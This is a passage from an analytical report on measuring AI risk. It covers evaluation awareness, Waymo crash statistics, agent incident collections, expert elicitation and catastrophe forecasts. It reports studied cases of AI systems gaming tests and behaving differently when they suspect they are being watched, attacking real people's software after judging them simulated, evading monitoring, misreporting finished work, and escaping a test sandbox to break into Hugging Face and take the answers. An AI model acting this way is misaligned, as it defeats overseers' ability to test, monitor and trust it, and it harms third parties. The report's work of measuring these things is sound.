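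The value of 0.96 is realistic for some tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering the possibility is weaker than believing it, and the figure alone does not determine f.

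Replayed conversations look much more like real use than traditional tests do. Williams and colleagues compared replayed conversations with real ones and with six groups of traditional tests, using GPT-5.2 and three measures. For the first measure, a separate copy of the model read each conversation and judged whether it was a test. The second was whether the model's written reasoning included a statement that it was being tested for alignment. The third was whether that reasoning included metagaming, which is any reasoning about how the model is being overseen.

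| Measure | Real use | Replayed | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 27% in alignment tests, none in capability tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8% to 76% |

The judge mostly relied on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. Its false alarms in real use largely involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. But these are averages over ordinary conversations with one model. A request that could lead the office agent to destroy records may look like a test, and a low average is weak evidence of how often the agent suspects a test in those few cases.

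### How recognition changes behaviour

The direction of the effect varies. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt a model into cheating and added one line saying it was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds, f is about 0.2 for Fable 5.2 and 0.9 for Fable 5.1, so a correction measured on an old version could be badly wrong for the new one.

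Another approach is to suppress the model's internal recognition that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved more.

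Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in agent safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

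A model may also justify harmful actions by reasoning that the situation is not real. During one of AISI's security tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people not involved in the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where its answer to a direct question was that attacking would harm real people. They therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

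An analyst therefore cannot assume that f is below 1, and developers rarely publish an estimate of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the lack of such an estimate for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, but gave little or no indication of whether those choices became better or worse. The office company could estimate f by giving its agent the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test, although the agent may still suspect a test when those signs are absent.

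### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers seldom have access to a developer's private conversations. Williams and colleagues tested whether they could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for sharing their chats. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. Their predicted failure rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using recent private data. In about 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat predictions correctly identified which would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

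*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the real rate, even though the conversations predate the behaviour. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most associated with agents, such as misreporting finished work, the prediction errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two-thirds of the replayed conversations had at most two user messages, so agentic failures had few chances to occur.

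Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 of the conversations using 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal something that also governs behaviour when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall scores may depend largely on ordinary failures. If the second explanation is right, the agreement provides little evidence about rare, severe failures.

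Public records of agents at work are starting to appear. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success. Outsiders could replay such sessions with a new model, but they would also need the code and files the original agent was working on to make the test realistic.

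## Observation: what records of systems in use show

After release, a company can count a system's real failures instead of predicting them. To calculate a failure rate, it also needs to know the exposure, which is how much the system was used. Records of both are unusually good for self-driving cars. Operators in the United States must report crashes to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, and one operator, Waymo, also publishes its mileage.

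By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
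| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The first row corresponds to about 182 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,023 over the same distance.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered the first 56.7 million miles. The method starts with police crash records and estimates of total miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates, and excludes freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars.

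Crash rates are generally higher in dense districts, so Waymo weights the human crash rate in each small area by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. The resulting human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

Waymo also corrects the injury benchmark for crashes not reported to police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police-reported count by 0.68. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the other two benchmarks, so those comparisons may understate its advantage.

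Crash rates also depend on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. A collision between two human drivers adds two crashed vehicles to the human record, but a collision between a Waymo car and a human driver adds only one to Waymo's. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles per million miles with the figure of 1.9 would overstate Waymo's rate relative to that of human drivers by 78%.

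The 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 79% to 85%, based on 182 injury crashes and accounting only for chance. It leaves out the uncertainty about unreported crashes, which Waymo says is hard to quantify and may differ between cities. The reduction would be 76% if drivers in these cities failed to report 10% of injury crashes, and 87% if they failed to report half.

### A rate ratio worked through

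Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety approached the reporting problem from the other side. Instead of raising the human count, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, lowered Waymo's. They read the crash reports and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each incident. For 372 incidents with driverless Waymo cars through 2024, they answered "yes" for 25 and "maybe" for 39. They counted both groups, which gives 64 crashes in 49.957 million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 901,525 police-reported crashes in 221,992 million miles. The rate ratio is

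(64 / 49.957) / (901,525 / 221,992) = 1.28 / 4.06 = 0.32,

so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. The logarithm of a rate ratio roughly follows a bell curve, with a standard error that depends only on the two counts:

√(1/64 + 1/901,525) = 0.125.

Dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.125), or 1.28, gives a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 64 Waymo crashes, so more data on human drivers would hardly narrow the interval.

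Which incidents are counted has a much larger effect. Waymo's rate would be 88% lower than the human rate if only the 25 definite cases counted, but about 80% higher if all 372 incidents did, because most of the 372 were contacts too minor for an ordinary driver to report.

The size of the estimated reduction also depends on the human benchmark. For injury crashes in San Francisco, the human rate is 1.27 per million miles in the Institute's study (Teoh and colleagues) and 6.71 in Waymo's. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from location, since the Institute's study used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Even so, Waymo's injury rate in the city was lower than the human rate in both studies, by about 76% in the Institute's and 90% in Waymo's.

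### Why the same miles say less about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in 50 million miles driven by Waymo cars. Human drivers in their data had 4,895 fatal crash involvements, or 0.022 per million miles. A fleet with the human rate would average 1.1 involvements over 50 million miles and would have a 33% chance of having none.

By June 2026, the number of fatal crashes expected at the human rate had risen to about six. Waymo says this is still too little driving to test deaths separately, so it combines them with serious injuries. If its true rate of fatal crashes were half the human rate, it would expect three. Only a count of zero or one would be clear evidence of an improvement, and the chance of a count that low would be 20%. The total mileage is also slightly below the 275 million miles without a death that the RAND study required.

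### What an average rate hides

Waymo's improvement varies widely with the type of crash. It had 96% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark in collisions between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer in rear-end crashes, which now make up nearly half of its injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40% less often, but the uncertainty interval for that second figure just includes no difference.

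The published comparison also does not cover freeways. In the Institute's data, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on freeways and interstates, and Waymo still has too few miles there for a separate comparison. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caveat that the cars have driven only on urban roads mapped in advance.

If few of Waymo's miles are on freeways, adding them to the total can hide a much higher crash rate there. Suppose 1% of its miles were on freeways and its injury crash rate there was 2 per million miles, three times its rate on other roads. The overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.68. A regulator deciding whether to allow driverless cars on freeways therefore needs a separate freeway rate, even if its uncertainty interval is wide.

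### Empty cars

Critics also point out that robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, so fewer people can get hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty car. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect across several operators. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes in the comparison and 66% of the human ones. When the driverless car had someone inside, that share rose to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. This adjustment is rough because cars carrying passengers travel on different routes and at different times from empty ones.

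Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles. It also says that its airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. These points make it unlikely that empty cars explain most of the reduction. Teoh and colleagues say that having fewer people at risk may itself be a benefit, provided that robotaxis do not add too much traffic.

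They also caution that beating the average driver does not make a car "safe", since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo answers that comparing its cars with the average driver shows their effect on the roads as they are now. It also cites a comparison with newer cars, which have better safety features than the average car, in which Waymo had 90% fewer injury insurance claims.

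### Rates from chatbots and agents

AI developers can count both how often their systems fail and how much they are used, but the few failure rates they have published have different denominators. Williams and colleagues' graders flagged fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 real GPT-5.4 replies. Anthropic reported that 0.8% of agent actions were irreversible. In the coding data that Zhang studied, 2% of sessions involved evading monitoring.

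These percentages cannot be ranked directly because some are rates per reply and others are rates per conversation. At 322 per 100,000 replies, a conversation with ten replies has a 3.2% chance of containing at least one fabricated fact, if the replies fail independently. That is about ten times the rate per reply for the same behaviour.

None of the three figures is a rate of harm, either. For the office agent, a useful rate would be confirmed wrongful deletions per million tasks, with permanent losses listed separately. The company would also have to state which clients' tasks it monitored and what share of deletions its checks detect.

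### Collections of incidents

Outsiders mostly have collections of incidents, which record failures but not how much the systems were used. Reward Hacking in the Wild published 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, gathered from public posts on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model sorted them by type and rated the severity of 41% as negligible, 38% as minor, 17% as significant and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm.

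The 3.4% is a share of reports, not the chance that a task ends in severe harm or that a misbehaving agent causes it. In the 20,574 coding sessions described earlier, only 0.07% of misbehaviour episodes fell into the most severe class. The two definitions of "severe" probably differ, but if they matched, people would have to be about 50 times as likely to report a severe episode as a milder one to produce the difference.

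METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, and 25 of them (57%) involved both overreach and deception. METR chose the cases for clear misconduct, so this percentage cannot be applied to agents in general. *News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis* (Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2026) uses news reports to estimate, among other things, how often a type of AI system appears together with a particular hazard. If 30 of 100 news stories about hiring software concerned discrimination, the 30% would describe what journalists covered, and the share of job applicants who suffered discrimination could be far higher or lower.

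Collections differ in what they count as one incident. The OECD's incident monitor has a single entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), that refers to a study of nearly 700 cases. Federal crash reports, by contrast, can include several records of one incident. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, partly because the robotaxi company Cruise and its owner, General Motors, both reported the same crashes.

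Blaming the AI can also be a mistake. In 107 of those 977 incidents, a person was driving the car manually. A client who blames the office agent for missing files may have deleted them, or may have given an instruction that a human assistant would also have misread. Reward Hacking in the Wild describes its entries as "Reports, not verified events".

Even in compulsory crash reports, the operators' written descriptions can omit important facts. Jang used a language model to classify crashes from these descriptions, then checked the results against separate coded fields. In 26 crashes, the damaged areas indicated that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way. An airbag deployed in 112 crashes, and at least 20 of the descriptions did not mention it. An analyst who relied only on the text would have missed these facts. Voluntary posts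 about agents have no coded fields to check them against.

### When reports double and the failure rate falls

The expected number of reports is

exposure × failure probability × share of failures that people report.

Suppose the office agent becomes popular, its developer improves it, and news coverage makes clients more likely to complain in public:

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
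| Wrongful deletions per million tasks | 100 | 40 |
| Wrongful deletions | 100 | 160 |
| Share reported in public | 10% | 12.5% |
| Public reports | 10 | 20 |

Reports have doubled, although the failure rate has fallen by 60%. Total deletions have still risen, so clients as a group are worse off. An incident collection contains only the last row, and many other combinations of values in the rows above would produce the same two numbers.

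Analysts can sometimes find a substitute for missing exposure data. Most robotaxi operators publish little or no mileage, so Jang used a method called quasi-induced exposure. It uses the number of times other drivers rear-end a car in place of mileage, because that number depends largely on how much the car drives. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. The method would exaggerate the difference if driverless cars provoked rear-end crashes by braking abruptly, but Jang found no sign of this in the data.

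An outsider could try the same approach on the office agent by comparing reports of deletions with complaints about something unrelated, such as failed logins. If both grew with use and people's reporting habits stayed the same, a falling ratio of deletion reports to login complaints would suggest that the agent had improved.

### The dispute over the 2026 agent incidents

The best-known agent incident of 2026 happened during a developer's own testing. According to *Reward Hacking in the Wild*, OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test of hacking ability. They used stolen credentials and software flaws to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and reached the answers to the test. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that hundreds of agents took part. They also describe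 cases that came to light over two weeks around the start of September, including one in which agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions.

These cases are not enough to calculate a failure rate. An analyst would have to decide whether to count the Hugging Face attack as one incident or as hundreds, and would need to know how many similar tests had passed without trouble. OpenAI had also reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks, so the conditions differed from ordinary use. Investigators were looking for such events by September, so the cluster of discoveries that month does not mean that the events were becoming more frequent.

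Kapoor and Narayanan consider the incidents mainly a security failure, and argue that known controls would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. These agents were bad at hiding their traces, which they see as support for their view that dangerous behaviour will become visible before it can do serious harm. They concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

Ajeya Cotra, one of three outside researchers who investigated the attack at OpenAI, took a much graver view. According to Globaia, Cotra wrote that it felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" and warned that later agents might cover their tracks.

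Part of this disagreement concerns the last term in the formula for reports. If agents become better at concealment, the share of incidents detected will fall, and the number recorded could fall even while the risk grows. Incident counts cannot show whether this is happening. Planting known failures to test the monitors gives only partial evidence, because planted failures may be easier to spot than those an agent is trying to hide.

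### Testing whether a rate has changed

Teoh and colleagues counted 16 police-reportable Waymo crashes in 9.1 million miles in 2023 and 47 in 40.0 million miles in 2024. The rate fell by a third, from 1.75 to 1.18 crashes per million miles, but the fall could be due to chance. If the true rate had stayed the same, each of the 63 crashes would have had an 81% chance of happening in 2024, because 81% of the miles were driven that year. The expected number for 2024 would then be about 51, with an 11% chance of 47 or fewer. The data are therefore compatible with no improvement.

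The test assumes that both periods used the same definition of a failure. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the amount of property damage that makes a crash reportable. Reports of minor crashes could fall after that date even if the cars drove as before. Operators must still report every injury and airbag deployment, so counts of those events are safer to compare.

Frequent checking also makes false alarms more likely. If the office company tests each month's failures against the usual rate, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. The company could lower the monthly chance to 0.42%, which keeps the yearly chance just under 5%, but it would then take longer to notice a real change.

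With a running likelihood ratio, the company can check as often as it likes. Suppose permanent losses normally occur once a month, and the company wants to detect a doubling. It starts the ratio at 1, doubles it after each loss, and multiplies it by e^(−1), or 0.37, for each month of normal use. If the rate has not changed, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The company can raise an alarm at 20 and restart the ratio when it updates the agent.

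If an update doubles the rate, the alarm takes about nine months on average to go off. Restorable deletions are much more common, at 100 a month, and the same method would detect a rise to 120 in less than two months. The company still has to monitor both rates, since they can move in opposite directions. It should also count failures with a shared cause as one event. Otherwise, five losses from a single corrupted index would set off the alarm.

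## Expert judgement: elicited probabilities and forecasts

The office agent has never destroyed the shared archive of all clients, so the company has no such failures to count and must rely partly on judgement to estimate the probability. Judgement also fills gaps in estimates that otherwise rest on data. For example, the company may know how often the agent destroys a client's records, but no test of the agent measures how likely the client is to sue.

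### Eliciting a probability step by step

A single expert may misread the question or be overconfident. Structured elicitation is meant to reduce both problems. One common procedure is the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used for AI-assisted cyberattacks. For the archive, it would work like this:

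1. Define the event. "The agent damages the archive" is too vague. "Within twelve months, the agent makes at least half of all client folders unrecoverable, including from backups" gives every expert the same question.
2. Estimate privately. Each expert studies the evidence and writes down a best guess and a range before hearing the others.
3. Discuss. The experts compare their reasons, to clear up ambiguities and share evidence. They do not have to agree.
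4. Revise. Each expert gives a second estimate.
5. Combine. The analyst merges the second estimates with a formula.

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argues that experts on a large forecasting panel probably misread one long, complex question. The organisers reworded their description of the result but maintained that their main findings held.

The result also depends on how the analyst combines the experts' estimates. Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of losing the archive at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The ordinary average is 1 in 272, and 91% of it comes from the highest estimate. The median is 1 in 1,000. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is about 1 in 2,150.

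### Equal weights or earned weights

These formulas treat the three experts as equally good. Roger Cooke's method instead tests them on questions whose answers the analyst knows. For each question, the expert gives a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value with a 50% chance and a high value with a 95% chance. If a good judge answers 20 questions, the truth should fall below the low value about once, between the low and middle values about nine times, between the middle and high values about nine times, and above the high value about once.

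The calibration score is the approximate chance that a good judge would do at least as badly as this expert did. If the misses are split evenly between too high and too low, and the other answers evenly around the middle value, the scores are:

| Answers outside the low and high values, out of 20 | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.0001 |

To get the expert's weight, the analyst multiplies this score by a second one that rewards narrow ranges. If two experts give equally narrow ranges, one with six misses gets a tenth of the weight of one with two misses.

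Equal weighting needs no test questions and doesn't lower an expert's weight because of bad luck. Under Cooke's method, a well-calibrated expert still has roughly a 10% chance of scoring 0.10 or less. The method also needs test questions that resemble the real one. The company could ask about restorable deletions, since it sees 100 a month, but an expert who predicts those well may know little about how the archive could fail.

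### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The Brier score measures accuracy more broadly. It is the average of

(forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

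Suppose a backup fails in two months out of ten. One forecaster gives a 20% probability of failure every month. Another gives 60% in the two months when it fails and 10% in the other eight.

| Forecasts | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every month | (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) / 10 | 0.16 |
| 60% in bad months, 10% in others | (2 × 0.4² + 8 × 0.1²) / 10 | 0.04 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated but gives no warning of the bad months. For real forecasts, *AI forecasting in 2026* reports scores as of October 2025 of 0.081 for superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and 0.101 for the model GPT-4.5.

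Neither measure can check a single forecast of a rare event. Calibration compares probabilities with how often events happen across many forecasts, so it does not apply to one. For the Brier score, suppose one expert gives the archive a 1 in 1,000 chance of being lost next year and another says 1 in 100. If it survives, their scores are 0.000001 and 0.0001, both nearly perfect, and the evidence favours the first expert by a ratio of only 1.009 (99.9% to 99%). If it is lost, the evidence favours the second by ten to one, but the first may still have been right, because events with a 1 in 1,000 chance sometimes happen. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 comparable years without a loss to reject 1 in 100 with 95% confidence, and about 3,000 to reject 1 in 1,000.

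### Turning benchmark scores into probabilities

Murray and colleagues asked experts to translate test results into a probability of harm. They studied one step, developing and deploying the malware, in a scenario where a criminal group attacks a large American company. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated that the group would have a 25% chance of succeeding at this step without AI.

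The test was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, each labelled with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. The experts saw five puzzles in order of difficulty. For each, they estimated the group's chance of success with a language model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder. They had 15 minutes per puzzle, including discussion.

Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts. Seven answered every question, and the researchers removed two of those for misreading it. The experts had worked in two separate groups. The averages of the remaining five experts' second estimates, calculated here from the published answers to the first four puzzles, are far apart:

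| Fastest human time on the hardest puzzle the model can solve | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |

In the last row, Group A's estimated uplift (the increase over 25%) is four times Group B's. Group A reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model this capable would help them a lot. Group B answered that real malware work involves many connected problems, which isolated puzzles do not test. Discussion narrowed the differences within each group on this puzzle but widened the gap between the groups from 18 to 25 percentage points, so the five estimates are closer to two independent opinions than to five.

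Murray and colleagues combined the groups' estimates and concluded that 2024 models raised the chance of success to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%. Some participants felt that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty had led them to give higher estimates. More puzzles would not settle the disagreement, because it is about what puzzle results imply for real attacks. Murray and colleagues recommend uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with the actual task.

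Researchers have since used elicitation on a larger scale. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI models reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies the IDEA protocol to risk models with tens of parameters, each estimated at five levels of AI capability.

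### Forecasts of an AI catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. In May and June 2026 it asked how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe, meaning that within five years more than a tenth of everyone alive at the outset has died. That would be more than 800 million deaths. In September the institute launched a dashboard on which four leading language models forecast a similar event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives both sets of medians:

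| By the end of | Experts | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |

If we read the medians as one forecaster's view, the experts' figures imply a risk of about 0.07% a year until 2030 and 0.09% a year over the next two decades, while the models' figures imply a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% a year. The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Even where the models agree, their estimates are not independent, since different models tend to make the same errors.

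The experts' answers depended heavily on how fast they assumed AI would progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median probability for 2030 was 0.08% if AI remains a capable assistant, and 1% if it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. For 2050, the figures were 1% and 5%.

The definition of the event matters even more. The median expert gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a Delphi study of 272 experts, put the chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. That study defined "catastrophic" as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm, so its result does not contradict the 0.3% estimate.

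A median also hides disagreement. Across its questions about AI, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to differences between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

### How good the forecasters are

Language models now forecast about as well as professionals on short-term questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). A year earlier they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

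A second, more disputed comparison appeared in July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, also suspects that some systems copy prices from prediction markets. The Metaculus result avoids the problem of old human forecasts because its professionals answered the same questions in the same season as the AI systems. But *FutureEval Spring Results* gives Tesla's quarterly deliveries as a typical question, and skill at such questions is weak evidence of skill at forecasting a catastrophe by 2050.

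Forecasts of AI progress itself have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics in about 2054. Todd dates the first such solution to September 2026.

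These misses all occurred because the trend was faster than most people assumed, so they are closer to one large error than to many separate ones. They suggest that the panel's rapid scenario deserves more weight, which would move the 2030 forecast from 0.3% towards 1%. They are weaker evidence about how much harm a given level of capability does. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and GDP so far.

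### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on forecasts of human extinction from AI. They start from a principle of legitimacy. A state that imposes costly restrictions owes the public a justification, so the forecaster has to be able to convince a sceptic. They see only three ways to do that:

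- Induction uses the record of similar events. Insurers have past accidents, but extinction by AI resembles nothing in the record.
- Deduction uses a reliable theory. It works for asteroids, because physics and thousands of small impacts together give the frequency of large ones. AI risk depends on technical progress and politics, for which no such theory exists.
- Subjective judgement remains, and its results vary enormously. In a 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts gave extinction by 2100 a chance between 0.25% and 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

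They argue that a good track record does not justify relying on the third way, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI risk and because overestimating rare events barely affects a forecaster's score. They also suspect that most forecasters share a bias, since people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or forecast it, and averaging forecasts would not remove that bias. They accept forecasts of AI milestones and do not object to companies using risk forecasts privately.

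Their claim about scores is too strong. They compare a forecaster who knows every true probability with one who differs only in never going below 1%. They calculate that telling the two apart takes around a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score. That assumes the two forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, most of the noise cancels and about 100,000 forecasts are enough with either score. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a probability below 1%, so a tournament devoted to such events could tell the two apart. It would still not show who is right about AI, because skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over either.

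They also say that scoring rules push uncertain forecasters towards the high end of their range. A forecaster torn equally between one in a million and 1% should report the average, about 0.5%. But that average is also the right figure for calculating an expected loss, so it is not a forecasting error.

Lohn (2026) raises a newer objection in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, which is that a single probability mixes evidence with ignorance. For example, a die might have one side with a star, two blank sides and three sides nobody has seen. The evidence guarantees that at least one side in six has a star, and Lohn calls this minimum the belief. Up to four sides in six could have one, and this maximum is the plausibility. A reasonable probability of rolling a star is one in three, the share of visible sides that have one.

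For AI, a stated probability of 25% could mean a belief and a plausibility of 25%, with no ignorance, or a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%. Asking experts for both numbers would show which they mean. Lohn concedes that these numbers are as hard to elicit accurately as probabilities, and that different rules for combining experts' judgements can give strange and conflicting results. A range from 0.1% to 99.7% also gives a decision maker little guidance.

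Hickman (2024), who works at Metaculus, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities are useful even for such events, partly because they let others track who predicts AI progress well. A more basic reply is that decisions imply a probability anyway. Suppose a safeguard would fully protect the office company's $50 million archive. Judged by expected loss, it is worth buying only if the yearly chance of losing the archive exceeds the safeguard's cost divided by $50 million. A company that declines it acts as if the chance were lower, whether or not anyone has stated a number. With the three experts' estimates, which ran from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the decision looks like this:

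| Yearly cost of the safeguard | Break-even probability | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | 1 in 125,000 | Yes, on every estimate |
| $50,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Depends on the expert |
| $1,000,000 | 1 in 50 | No, on any estimate |

The reply shows that nobody avoids the question by refusing to give a number, since a government that leaves AI development unrestricted also acts as if the risk lies on one side of a break-even value. But the reply does not make any expert's estimate accurate, and the decision in the second row depends on the kind of number that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. Their argument against treating 2% by 2050 as a measurement is convincing, though it does not show that the risk is small. They also place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, which is a political principle that statistics cannot settle.

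Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that suit a range of estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. The second condition is stricter than the table's first row. Every expert's estimate justifies buying the $400 safeguard, but this condition would rule it out unless the safeguard had some other benefit. For the $50,000 safeguard, another round of elicitation would probably add little. The company would learn more by checking whether any copy of the agent can reach the whole archive and its backups.

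## Risk models that combine the evidence

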